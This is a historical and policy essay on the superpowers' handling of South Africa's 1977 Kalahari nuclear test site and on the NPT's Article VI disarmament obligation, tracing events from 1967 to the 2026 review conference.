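By 1977 Washington had lost some of its leverage over the South African programme. In 1975 congressional pressure stopped shipments of highly enriched uranium to Safari-1, a US-supplied research reactor. The following year Congress questioned the sale of two American power reactors for a station at Koeberg, and South Africa bought French ones instead. Rabinowitz, in *Interview with former South African Foreign Minister R.F. "Pik" Botha*, recounts that the Ford administration thought the French sale worse for nonproliferation because France attached weaker safeguards to its exports. In early August 1977 the State Department was holding up another 26 kilograms of highly enriched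 uranium (about enough for one bomb by the IAEA's measure) to make South Africa more cooperative, according to NZPA's *U.S. delays shipment of uranium to S. Africa*.

### A warning from Moscow

On 3 and 4 July 1977 a Soviet reconnaissance satellite passed over Vastrap, a remote part of the Kalahari south of the border with Botswana. South African engineers had drilled two shafts there for underground explosions, each about 750 feet (230 metres) deep.

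The Soviet government told Washington about the site on 6 August. According to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023), the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, asked President Carter for "energetic efforts" by the United States and other governments to prevent a new nuclear state from emerging. Brezhnev also wrote to the leaders of Britain, France and West Germany. In a letter of 8 August, he asked the British prime minister, James Callaghan, to put pressure on South Africa, according to The Telegraph's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*.

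That same day, the Soviet news agency TASS published the accusation. Warren Christopher, then acting secretary of state, told Carter in *South African Nuclear Development* (1977) that the United States had no evidence of a test site in the Kalahari or anywhere else in South Africa.

Two days later he sent the White House a draft reply to Brezhnev, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977). In it he agreed that the two countries had a special responsibility to prevent proliferation, and asked for the site's coordinates, size and layout. He reported that South Africa had promised "in absolute terms" to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. He also complained about the press statement, pointing out that Washington had avoided public comment when it raised sensitive cases with Moscow.

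### Who found the site first

Bidgood reports that, according to declassified records, the United States took its first images of the site on 4 July, more than a month before the Soviet message. The Telegraph suggests that Washington had pictures similar to Moscow's and did not tell London about them until after Brezhnev's letter.

Christopher's memo makes deliberate concealment unlikely. He was writing secretly to the president, whom he had no obvious reason to mislead, and two days later he asked Moscow where the site was. More probably, an American satellite had photographed the shafts but nobody had studied the pictures, or analysts had studied them but had not told the State Department. Bidgood does not settle this question or explain what led the Americans to look at that stretch of desert at the same time as the Soviets.

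Soviet officials seem to have acknowledged only satellites as their source. An American intelligence official credited new high-resolution cameras made by the Carl Zeiss works in East Germany, according to NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, which relays a New York Times report. Better cameras would not explain why Soviet analysts were interested in that part of the Kalahari. Bidgood thinks Moscow probably risked exposing a spy in South Africa by warning Washington.

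It is plausible, but unproved, that a spy told the Soviets about the site. American satellites had photographed it without anyone realizing what was there, so the Soviet satellite passes are only weak evidence that Moscow identified it from pictures alone. Soviet analysts recognized the site, while the Americans apparently did so only after Moscow's warning, and a tip from inside South Africa would explain the difference. If there was a spy, the TASS report probably put that person in more danger than the private message did, because South African counter-intelligence could read the report.

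### Two weeks of pressure

American analysts confirmed most of the Soviet story within a week. On 13 August the State Department official Philip Farley (1977), in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, judged it probable that South Africa had built an underground test site. He could not tell whether a test was imminent and did not expect better information soon. But he wanted to act immediately, partly because a UN conference against apartheid was due to open in Lagos on 22 August. He also feared that another government might take the matter to the UN Security Council before Washington was ready. His plan had four main steps:

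1. On 15 August the American ambassador, William Bowdler, would warn South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, that any further step towards a nuclear explosive would have the most serious consequences.
2. The United States would ask France to join it in requesting an inspection of the site. A third country or the IAEA might also take part, to make the findings more credible.
3. If South Africa refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation with it.
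4. If inspectors did find a test site, South Africa would have to dismantle it, promise never to test, accept safeguards on all its nuclear plants and start to join the NPT.

Farley thought South Africa would almost certainly refuse an inspection unless the site had some other purpose, so Washington would learn nearly as much from a refusal as from a visit. He was also prepared to let South Africa dismantle the site without admitting what it was, if it met the other conditions.

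France mattered most because it was supplying the Koeberg reactors. On 14 August, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance appealed to French foreign minister Louis de Guiringaud in the State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977). Vance said that South Africa's talk of "peaceful purposes" resembled India's position on its 1974 explosion, and that Washington was asking Moscow to avoid any action in the next week that might interfere. According to NZPA, Carter told Brezhnev on 15 August that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet report.

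Britain, France and West Germany agreed to help, though the British were more cautious and wanted to tell the South Africans that the charge was serious "if true". The State Department (1977) urged them in a cable of 20 August to drop the qualification, because the British had received the raw intelligence and the French had already cited American evidence to the South Africans.

By then Washington had reduced its own demands. On 19 August Vance explained the American evidence to Botha in the *Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha* (1977). The same day he told his diplomats that he still wanted an inspection by 21 August but would not insist on one. In the State Department's *Possible South African Weapons Program* (1977), Vance offered to take South Africa's word on three points:

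- It did not have nuclear explosives and did not intend to develop them, even for peaceful purposes.
- The Kalahari site was not for testing them.
- There would be no nuclear test of any kind in South Africa.

The Lagos conference had given American officials a reason to hurry, and it now led them to accept less than they wanted from South Africa. In a cable on the day the conference opened, the State Department (1977) still hoped for a full South African answer that it could make public.

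In a 1977 White House staff memo, *South African Nuclear Problem*, Henry Richardson warned that the South Africans were probably "stonewalling to buy time". He thought they might be clearing incriminating material from the site or, less likely, preparing an early test.

Carter cared more about preventing a test than about getting a confession. *Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew* (Pierce, 2023) quotes a note Carter wrote on a memo from his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. If the South Africans had to lie about their plans, Carter wrote, "let them do so—Let them save face". Brzezinski rejected the idea of demanding that South Africa dismantle the site, calling it "too much to ask". This approach made agreement easier but left South Africa with its shafts and enrichment plant.

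On 22 August Christopher told Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, that South Africa had promised not to develop or test nuclear explosives. Dobrynin called this a first step in the right direction, according to the State Department's *Dobrynin Informed About South African Assurances*. Christopher did not mention the assurance Washington had sought about the purpose of the Kalahari site, perhaps because he saw little point in asking Moscow to accept a claim his own colleagues did not believe.

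Carter announced the promise not to test at a press conference the next day. On 24 August the South African prime minister, John Vorster, said in Cape Town that his government was still seriously considering the NPT and would discuss it with the United States. Within a week another minister, Owen Horwood, undercut these assurances by saying that if South Africa wished to do other things with its nuclear potential, "we will jolly well do so". Botha intervened and Horwood issued an explanation, which the newspaper report in Papers Past presented as a sign of official embarrassment.

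### From the London meeting to the arms embargo

On 6 September Brzezinski (1977) recorded that Carter had approved further approaches to Moscow and five allied governments. Two weeks later, at the nuclear exporters' meeting in London, American and British officials discussed South Africa's aims. According to *South African Nuclear Intentions* (Mallaby, 1977), the Americans thought South Africa wanted to "be on the brink of having a nuclear weapons capability". Western governments might then press it less hard over its racial policies. Such an aim would explain why South Africa was willing to give up a test but would not let inspectors into the plant that could make bomb material.

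On 4 November the UN Security Council unanimously imposed a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa. The immediate cause was an October crackdown on black opposition groups and the press. The resolution also barred states from helping South Africa develop nuclear weapons, but it did not ban civilian nuclear trade. The embargo was therefore mainly a response to apartheid, although the Kalahari affair had made nuclear help to South Africa harder to defend.

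### Joint, separate and hostile moves

Some of what the superpowers did was joint, but much of it was separate or openly hostile:

| Part of the episode | What the superpowers did |
|---|---|
| Intelligence | Moscow gave the warning, and Washington confirmed the site and told Moscow so |
| Pressure on South Africa | The United States, Britain, France and West Germany applied it without Moscow |
| Timing | Washington asked Moscow to hold back for a week, and later reported South Africa's answer |
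| Press | Soviet media accused the West of helping South Africa to get a bomb |
| UN General Assembly, September | Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, criticized American nuclear help in terms an American diplomat called "careful and moderate" |

The Soviet Union took no part in the approaches to South Africa because it had no relations with the government there. Bidgood describes the cooperation as "sustained, multi-faceted, and successful" and writes that senior officials worked closely behind the scenes. The August documents show a narrower exchange, in which the Soviet Union warned the United States, which then handled the diplomacy. White House officials told reporters at the end of the month that there had been several follow-up exchanges with Moscow and then none.

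Although hostile, the Soviet accusations gave Washington an argument to use with South Africa. The instructions of 19 August directed Vance's diplomats to tell South Africa that the United States could hold off demands for international action only if it had firm South African assurances to show. That argument was more persuasive with TASS publicizing the test site and African governments about to meet in Lagos. Moscow probably had the conference in mind too. The British Foreign and Commonwealth Office (FCO) noted how close the Soviet campaign came to the meeting, according to a summary of its *South African Nuclear Situation*. The two governments do not seem to have coordinated, but Soviet publicity and American diplomacy worked together about as well as if they had.

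The State Department's *Non-Paper to Dobrynin on South African Nuclear Test Site* records that the United States and the Soviet Union took up the subject again in March 1978. A new Soviet message claimed that South Africa was finishing one test site, building another, constructing a reactor to make plutonium for weapons, and planning a large enrichment plant. Vance replied that Washington had no information about a second site or a plutonium reactor, and that South Africa had scaled back its enrichment plans to what its own power reactors would need.

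Washington and Moscow also disagreed about tactics. Moscow wanted to use the Security Council and thought the United States could do much more by itself. Vance thought an offer to continue some nuclear cooperation was more likely to bring South Africa into the treaty. He asked Moscow to consult him before taking further steps.

Parts of the second Soviet warning appear to have been wrong, since the bombs South Africa later built used enriched uranium from the Valindaba plant. That weakens the case that the warning came from a well-placed spy, or at least from one who knew the whole programme. American intelligence was no better informed. Eight months after the discovery, according to *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*, it was still "far from certain" what the South Africans were doing.

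### What each side risked

Moscow risked revealing how good its satellites were and perhaps exposing a spy. It also gave up part of a propaganda opportunity. As a White House official remarked at the time, the Soviet leaders could have simply denounced South Africa in public and blamed the Western governments that had supplied it with nuclear technology and fuel. They did some of this anyway, so they gave up less than the official suggested.

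The same White House officials said that the exchange over South Africa had also helped to improve Moscow's relations with Carter, which had been poor since he began criticizing the Soviet treatment of dissidents.

The main risk for Washington was diplomatic. Carter needed South Africa's help to settle the future of Namibia, which South Africa controlled, and to persuade the white government of neighbouring Rhodesia to accept majority rule. Washington also risked some embarrassment over its own nuclear cooperation with South Africa. In a statement prepared for the Lagos conference, the State Department (1977) defended this "limited program of peaceful nuclear cooperation" as a way to influence South Africa.

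Washington limited these losses by asking less of South Africa. It dropped its insistence on an inspection, did not demand that South Africa dismantle the site, and was still offering some nuclear cooperation in March 1978. According to Rabinowitz, Carter banned fuel shipments only at the very end of his presidency, after failing to get South Africa to join the NPT. Both governments took risks in August 1977, but neither gave up anything it valued very highly.

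### Six bombs

South Africa never carried out a known nuclear test, and in that sense the pressure worked. But in August 1977 it may have stopped only a rehearsal. South African officials later said that they had planned to leave out the uranium core, and that Valindaba had not yet made enough enriched uranium for a bomb. South Africa could not have carried out a real test until at least 1978. The warning still mattered, because South Africa could no longer use the site without the superpowers watching.

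American intelligence did not expect the promise to last. In *Information Items* on 22 August 1977, Brzezinski passed Carter an assessment that South Africa planned to go through all the stages of a weapons programme and would eventually test. Richelson, in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb*, credits the agencies with correctly judging that year that other countries could delay a South African bomb but not prevent it. South Africa built six bombs during the 1980s and was working on a seventh when it stopped, but it did not carry out the test the agencies had predicted.

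South Africa could not have deterred the Soviet Union with six bombs and no reliable way to deliver them. Rabinowitz explains that South African leaders meant the bombs to draw in the United States. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, it would prepare a test where Western intelligence could see it, and Washington would intervene to stop the crisis from getting worse. Botha said in 2010 that the idea was for others to notice the preparations, and "never to use" the bomb.

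The Kalahari affair may have encouraged this plan. Rabinowitz cites Mitchell Reiss, an American nonproliferation specialist, who thought South African leaders "could be forgiven" for expecting it to work, given how hard Washington had tried to prevent a test in 1977. Those efforts showed how much a test mattered to the United States, which made the threat of one more valuable. But South Africa never had to try the plan, and Rabinowitz points out that a test might have driven Washington further away.

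### A weaker promise to Reagan

On 15 May 1981 Botha met President Ronald Reagan at the White House. South Africa had spent billions on the Koeberg power station but had no fuel for it. The United States was holding uranium that it had enriched for South Africa and was pressing France not to supply fuel. According to Botha, he promised that South Africa would never explode a nuclear device without telling Washington first. Reagan then let France deliver the fuel. In 1982 South Africa exchanged its uranium in the United States for enriched uranium in France, and the first Koeberg reactor started in 1984.

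This was a weaker promise than the one South Africa had made in 1977. Carter had sought and announced an assurance that it would never test, while Reagan accepted a promise to give notice before a test, and South Africa got its fuel. This fits the pattern Rabinowitz and Miller describe, in which Washington settled for a country keeping its bomb hidden.

The evidence for the bargain is mixed. Secretary of State Alexander Haig did not mention Botha's promise when he summarized the visit five days later. The passage Rabinowitz quotes from South Africa's record confirms that Reagan agreed to help with fuel and that Botha denied any intention to test, but it does not mention prior notice either. American officials had told South Africa two months earlier that they might support French deliveries, and Rabinowitz concedes that Reagan might have allowed the fuel shipments anyway.

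Pik Botha said that his promise mattered again around 1988, when people at Armscor, the state arms company, wanted to carry out a test. At a meeting, he objected that South Africa could not do so without informing the Americans, and he threatened to resign if the test went ahead. The president, P. W. Botha, supported him. If this account is accurate, a private promise to Washington helped to prevent a test even after South Africa had the bomb. But the only published account of the meeting is Pik Botha's own, and it reflects better on him than on anyone else.

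In September 1988, both superpowers were urging South Africa to sign the NPT, according to a newspaper report cited by the historian Martha van Wyk. South Africa ended the programme in late 1989, destroyed its bombs and signed the treaty in July 1991. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the six bombs in 1993. Van Wyk stresses that American efforts coincided with the end of Soviet support for South Africa's enemies in the region. The programme's leaders had justified the bomb mainly by the Soviet threat, so Moscow may have done more to end the programme by withdrawing from southern Africa than by joining Washington in urging South Africa to sign.

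### The flash of September 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, designed to detect nuclear tests, recorded a flash that intelligence agencies placed in the South Atlantic area. Carter wrote in his diary that day that it was either South Africa, Israel using a ship, "or nothing". The State Department's *South Africa Nuclear Program* shows that Vance then instructed the ambassador in Pretoria to raise the matter privately with the prime minister. South Africa denied any knowledge of a test.

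Burr and Cohen (2016), in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*, set out the rival explanations. A CIA-sponsored panel of scientists found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. A White House panel concluded that the flash was probably not nuclear, and suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the ageing satellite or reflected sunlight near it. A senior defence intelligence official called the White House panel's report a "whitewash". Aircraft found no fallout, but the US Naval Research Laboratory reported underwater sounds typical of a nuclear explosion at sea and traced them to the area of South Africa's Prince Edward Islands.

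Burr and Cohen believe the flash detected by a US Vela satellite in 1979 was a nuclear test, most likely by Israel and possibly with South African help. American nuclear intelligence specialists thought at the time that South Africa lacked the skill to make such a small device. Even if South Africa helped Israel carry out a test, it may not have broken the letter of its 1977 promise, which covered tests "in South Africa".

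The Carter administration also had strong reasons not to find Israel responsible. Carter had brokered a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months earlier, and American nonproliferation law might have required sanctions. A finding against Israel would have done far more damage to American interests than the Kalahari affair had, though that doesn't prove that anyone influenced the panel.

### An easy country to agree about

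South Africa was isolated in 1977. Apartheid had made it an embarrassment to Western governments, and few other countries would have taken its side. The war in Angola gave Moscow its own reason to prevent a South African bomb. Moscow feared such a bomb as it had feared a West German one in the 1960s, and in both cases only Western governments could restrain the country.

The episode nevertheless fits the collusion account somewhat better than the policing account. Coe and Vaynman expect each superpower to avoid exploiting the other's difficulties with a friendly state. If Moscow had kept quiet and South Africa had tested a bomb, the Western countries that supplied South Africa's nuclear industry would have lost much of their influence in Africa, but Moscow warned them. The policing account does not easily explain the warning, but fear of a South African bomb explains it without any wider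 understanding between the superpowers.

The United States was less willing to confront Israel, which it valued more than South Africa. In 1977 American officials also worried that the two countries were working together on nuclear weapons. Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin denied it but evaded questions about other nuclear cooperation, according to Burr and Cohen. Carter decided not to press him further for the time being.

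## Article VI and the fairness of the exemption

The United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons between them when they worked to stop a South African nuclear test in 1977. The NPT allowed them to keep these weapons and build more. In return they accepted Article VI, which requires every member of the treaty to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Other countries have complained ever since that this promise was too weak, or that the nuclear powers haven't kept it. If they are right, the rules may be unfair, and governments that resent the rules may be less willing to follow or enforce them.

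### How disarmament got into the treaty

The identical drafts that Washington and Moscow presented in August 1967 had no disarmament article. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015) traces how other governments obtained one. India, Sweden and several others had proposed a "package deal" in which countries without nuclear weapons would renounce them if the nuclear powers agreed to specific measures. These included a ban on all nuclear tests, an end to the production of bomb material, and cuts in American and Soviet weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain replied that no treaty was possible on those terms.

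Most of the non-aligned states backed down early, as Ford (2007) shows in *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. In September 1965 the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva disarmament committee wrote that a treaty should be "coupled with or followed by" steps to halt the arms race, which meant that the steps could wait. India's ambassador, V.C. Trivedi, explained that the eight were not asking for disarmament as part of the treaty. Egypt (then called the United Arab Republic) and Burma did ask for an article requiring particular steps, but without success.

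The compromise took shape in 1967. Canada suggested a declaration of intent, and the superpowers put one in the preamble of their August drafts. The next month Mexico proposed an article committing members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards a list of specific objectives. The superpowers kept the phrase, dropped the list and made the result Article VI of their January 1968 draft.

Jorge Castañeda, who introduced the Mexican text, called it an "imperfect obligation". He thought that insisting on immediate, specific measures would be "tantamount to opposing the very existence of a nonproliferation treaty". Sweden's ambassador, Alva Myrdal, conceded that a duty to reach agreements would "hardly be feasible in legal terms".

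Harries argues that these governments settled for so little because a treaty with a weak disarmament clause was still much better for them than no treaty. This is the bargain view, and it fits Mexico and Sweden well. But both superpowers also refused the package deal. The Soviet ambassador said that nonproliferation should not be "dependent on the solution of a whole series of other complex problems", and American negotiators agreed. If Moscow had supported the deal, perhaps just to embarrass Washington, the non-aligned states would have had a much stronger bargaining position. The collusion account helps to explain why Moscow didn't support it.

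Sweden also tried and failed to make a lack of progress on disarmament explicit grounds for leaving the treaty. The non-nuclear states got a regular review conference instead. British officials preparing to recommend it to West Germany wrote that it would let these states "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear". Myrdal asked what was supposed to happen if a review found the record unsatisfactory. The treaty has no provision for this, and in practice a dissatisfied government at a review conference can do little except refuse to approve the final document.

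### What Article VI requires

Article VI commits every member to pursue negotiations in good faith on stopping the nuclear arms race, on eliminating nuclear weapons, and on a treaty of general and complete disarmament, which would also cover conventional forces. Only the end of the arms race has anything like a deadline ("at an early date").

In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges unanimously added that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament. On this reading, Article VI requires governments to negotiate disarmament and to achieve it.

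Ford, a US State Department official when his article appeared, thinks the court was wrong. He objects that its opinion was only advisory and that nobody had asked the judges to interpret Article VI. His arguments from the treaty itself are stronger:

- The drafters knew how to write a firm obligation. In Articles I and II, states undertake not to transfer or acquire nuclear weapons. In Article VI, they undertake only to pursue negotiations.
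- The preamble expects states to eliminate their nuclear weapons under a treaty on general and complete disarmament. It also expects them to ease international tension in order to make this possible.
- A negotiation needs at least two willing parties. If one government makes serious offers and its rival rejects them all, the court's reading seems to put both in breach.

The negotiating history also supports Ford, since several governments asked for binding steps and did not get them. Gerard Smith, an American negotiator, said that Article VI "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement". Sagan, an American political scientist, agrees that the nuclear powers never committed themselves to complete disarmament, but thinks it is important to ask what a good-faith effort would involve.

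The law professor Daniel Joyner's view is closer to the court's. In a debate with Ford that the Carnegie Endowment (2011) summarized, Joyner argued that nonproliferation, disarmament and peaceful nuclear energy are linked and presumably equal purposes of the treaty. Ford answered that nonproliferation is its core. Joyner's book, which the Arms Control Association reviewed critically, describes the treaty as a contract in which each side gave something in return for what it received. Harries thinks the treaty might have been impossible to negotiate without Article VI.

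Many governments could not sign the treaty without Article VI, though the clause was weak and they knew when they signed that it set no date for disarmament. Ford's reading is the more convincing one legally. But even some of the treaty's negotiators expected more of the article. Timerbaev, a Soviet negotiator, later cited the court's wording as a statement of what the nuclear powers were obliged to do.

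Ford's reading also sets a standard that is very hard to fail, because outsiders have to judge whether a government is sincere. As Ford asks, "what country would own up to negotiating in bad faith?" He judged his own government's record to be excellent. The court's standard is easier to apply, at least to the nuclear powers as a group, because they have plainly not disarmed, but it can't establish which of them is to blame.

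### The arsenals after 1968

By the usual estimates, the world had just under 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and between 60,000 and 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and it has about 12,000 now. The total therefore grew by at least half in the treaty's first two decades and then fell by about four fifths.

By Ford's figures, the American stockpile peaked at 32,500 warheads in 1967, the year before the treaty opened for signature. By 1980 it had fallen by a quarter, to 24,300, while the Soviet stockpile had grown to 36,300. Other estimates show the Soviet stockpile growing until about 1986. The United States could say that it had fewer warheads than when it signed the treaty, but it was replacing old weapons with more accurate ones throughout this period, so the arms race had hardly ended "at an early date".

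Most of the cuts came as the Cold War ended. Ford argues that anyone who predicted them twenty years earlier might have seemed mad, and that unilateral cuts should count towards Article VI as much as negotiated ones. That seems reasonable, since the point of negotiating is to get rid of weapons. However, Article VI had by then been in force for almost two decades with little visible effect on the size of the arsenals. The timing suggests that the United States and Russia cut their weapons because they had stopped being enemies.

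### "Nuclear apartheid" and the case for unequal rules

India has been the best-known critic of the exemption. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended India's May 1998 nuclear tests in the Foreign Affairs article "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He asked why nuclear deterrence should not work for India if it works for Western countries.

The treaty's dividing line is also arbitrary. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and has a recognized right to keep nuclear weapons, while India tested ten years later and could join only by giving them up. Nothing about the two countries' behaviour or security explains why the treaty treats them differently.

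Harries accepts that the division is inherently unjust but argues that, for most countries most of the time, it threatens their interests far less than the further spread of nuclear weapons would. To make the rules equal, either the nuclear powers would have to disarm or every country would have to be allowed to build a bomb. The second option would leave most countries with more dangerous neighbours. The charge of apartheid is a good argument for disarmament, but India used it to defend building weapons of its own.

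According to Harries, India was already moving towards a nuclear weapon in the mid-1960s while demanding that others disarm. He describes an "uneasy overlap" between governments that disliked the treaty because it did too little about disarmament and those that privately wanted a bomb. This overlap is a reason to be suspicious of the critics' motives, but it doesn't show that their criticism was wrong.

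American allies resented the division too. Franz Josef Strauss, a powerful West German minister, called the treaty "a new Versailles", after the peace terms imposed on Germany in 1919. In March 1967 Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, asked the American national security adviser, Walt Rostow, how talks with the allies were going. Rostow replied that it was hard to get countries to appear to accept "third-class nuclear status". West Germany and Japan were asking for both a commitment to disarmament and firmer American nuclear protection. Full American disarmament would have ended that protection, so their main objection seems to have been to their lower status.

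Joseph Nye, the former Carter official, argued in the 1980s that unequal rules can be justified under certain conditions. His book *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) sets out five principles for states that rely on nuclear weapons. The superpowers' record on them is poor for most of the Cold War:

| Nye's principle | What the superpowers did |
|---|---|
| Self-defence is a just cause, but a limited one | Neither attacked anyone with nuclear weapons after 1945, though both used their arsenals to gain influence |
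| Never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons | Neither fired one in war after 1945, but NATO forces trained to use them in battle |
| Minimize harm to innocent people | American planners expected their 1961 war plan to kill 285 million people in the Soviet Union and China |
| Reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term | They came close to war over Cuba in 1962, and later agreed to limit their missiles |
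| Rely less on nuclear weapons over time | Their combined arsenals grew until the 1980s and then shrank quickly |

The war plan Ford describes is the clearest failure. With enough warning, the United States would have launched 3,500 weapons with a combined force equal to 7.8 billion tons of TNT. President Eisenhower told an aide that the briefing on an earlier version had frightened him. Ford says American planning later became less extreme. Very little is public about Soviet plans.

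By Nye's standards, the exemption was poorly justified when the two superpowers were enforcing it most actively, and better justified in the 1990s, when they were cutting their arsenals. But if the nuclear powers fail to meet their obligations, that doesn't mean others should arm. A South Korean bomb would have been just as dangerous to South Korea's neighbours whether or not Washington was negotiating in good faith.

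### Whether unkept promises weaken compliance

Many diplomats believe that other countries will stop supporting nonproliferation if the nuclear powers don't disarm. Fred Mulley, a British minister, told the Geneva committee during the negotiations that "without some progress in disarmament the non-proliferation treaty will not last". Sceptics see no connection between the two. At *Nonproliferation and Disarmament*, a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on the question in the early 2010s, the chairman, Michael Turner, described disarmament as "us giving up the weapons that we have". On that view, the United States would give up its own weapons for an uncertain benefit.

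Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, reviews the arguments on both sides. A shorter version, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, distinguishes four possibilities:

- **Direct linkage:** the nuclear powers' weapons or policies lead another country to build a bomb.
- **Indirect linkage:** countries that feel cheated refuse to help enforce the rules, which makes it easier for someone else to build one.
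- **No linkage:** countries decide for other reasons, such as a dangerous neighbour.
- **Reverse linkage:** disarmament makes American guarantees less credible, and allies build bombs to replace them.

Knopf concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for nonproliferation, but only modestly. Part of the reasoning is that the "no linkage" argument can't be true everywhere. Even if a country cares only about its regional rival, that rival may be a recognized nuclear power, as China is for India. So there is probably some linkage in some cases. This conclusion is fairly weak, because it means only that the effect is not zero. Knopf reached it by comparing arguments, and also describes the kinds of tests needed to measure the effect.

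Ford's main objection, in the New Paradigms Forum's *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?*, is that proliferation problems mostly got worse in the two decades after the Cold War, while the American and Russian arsenals were shrinking. Knopf answers that other countries pay less attention to the number of warheads than to whether the nuclear powers intend to keep some for ever, so ratifying the treaty that bans nuclear tests would impress them more than another round of cuts. This is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to disprove, because a supporter can always say that cuts which brought no extra cooperation were the wrong sort of signal.

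The evidence is easier to judge if joining the treaty, helping to enforce it and building weapons are treated separately.

The dates when countries ratified the treaty are consistent with linkage, but other events could also explain them. In Verdier's data, ratifications were slow between 1977 and 1991, when the arsenals were near their peak, and sped up after 1991, when they were falling. By then, the Soviet Union had also just broken up into new countries that had to decide whether to join, several regional conflicts had ended, and South Africa had given up its bombs. Nearly every country eventually joined even though none of the five nuclear powers had disarmed, so resentment may have delayed some governments but kept very few out.

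Knopf expects the strongest effect on enforcement. People often react emotionally to unfair treatment, even when this harms them, and governments may do the same. For example, they may weaken rules that protect them by refusing stricter inspections or limits on enrichment because the nuclear powers have not met their own obligations.

Ford offers a possible example in the New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"*. Meeting in Tehran in 2012, the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, unanimously endorsed Iran's interpretation of its rights under the NPT. Ford takes this as proof that President Obama's support for disarmament had improved the atmosphere at meetings without changing what governments did. A believer in linkage could say the countries were still angry about decades of broken promises. The episode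 fits both explanations, and it doesn't show how the same governments would have voted if the United States had done more.

There is very little sign that the superpowers' record on Article VI led other states to seek nuclear weapons. South Korea was reacting to American troop cuts and Taiwan to China's bomb, while Romania's leaders were already thinking about a bomb in 1967, before the treaty existed. India was responding to a nuclear power's weapons, as Knopf points out, but that power was China, which did not join the treaty until 1992. China had therefore made no promise under Article VI when India carried out its first explosion in 1974, so the explosion is evidence that India acted out of fear rather than in response to hypocrisy.

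Scheinman (2021) notes that about as many countries had nuclear weapons as thirty years earlier, since South Africa had given them up and North Korea had acquired them. If broken disarmament promises led directly to proliferation, the number of nuclear-armed countries should have grown.

The evidence for reverse linkage is thin as well. In an earlier project on security guarantees, Knopf found that allies judge an American guarantee by the quality of the relationship, the extent of military cooperation and the chance to consult. They pay little attention to the size of the American arsenal. Lanoszka similarly found that allies care most about American troops on their soil. The United States could probably have cut its arsenal further without frightening its allies into building nuclear weapons.

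### From the 1995 extension to 2026

The treaty's original 25-year term gave non-nuclear states one clear opportunity to demand more. Several American allies had insisted on a limit. The Italian ambassador in Geneva called a permanent treaty an "iron corset" and said that Italy wanted something more flexible. The Arms Control Association's *Disarmament* reports that when the term ended in 1995, many non-aligned states wanted a series of short extensions so that they could keep up the pressure. They agreed to a permanent treaty with a set of disarmament goals, including a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and early talks on ending the production of bomb material.

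Governments finished negotiating the test-ban treaty on time, but Harries reported in 2015 that it had not entered into force and that the talks on bomb material had not begun. The non-nuclear states had given up their main source of leverage for promises that the nuclear powers only partly kept. At the 2000 review conference, the nuclear powers went further, giving an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals and accepting thirteen practical steps. Ford argues that these steps were political statements with no legal force. Even if he is right, the nuclear powers had agreed to them, so other countries had reason to expect some progress.

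Dissatisfied governments then wrote their own treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021. It bans nuclear weapons for all its members without exception. This removes the unfairness of the NPT, but none of the members has nuclear weapons to give up. Before the treaty was adopted, Harries worried that a campaign for a ban could provide cover for governments that wanted to damage the NPT for less admirable reasons.

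New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to replace it mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal. In March President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal. In August Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, spoke of developing "rationally employable, limited options" for using nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with Nye's principle that they should never be treated as normal.

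These events make Article VI harder to satisfy even on Ford's narrow reading. He wrote that a government complies with the article if, and only if, it makes a good-faith effort to negotiate. It is difficult to see much recent effort by any of the nuclear powers, though each can blame its rivals for the lack of talks, and some of that blame may be fair.

The NPT review conference met in New York that spring. After four weeks, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May that there was no consensus on a final document. According to Perry World House, he had tried to save the document by cutting the draft to the treaty's most basic principles. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) identifies an important obstacle, a sentence in paragraph 15 which said that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The American delegation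 insisted on language criticizing Iran. Iran rejected it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear plants under IAEA safeguards.

Both sides had reasonable arguments. Many governments, including Western ones, wanted the conference to express concern that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. But Iran is a non-nuclear member of the treaty, and two countries with nuclear weapons had bombed plants it had opened to inspectors. The attacks also seem to have hindered inspections. Arete News later reported that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge over Iran's enriched uranium, and that Iran said the war had made inspections impossible.

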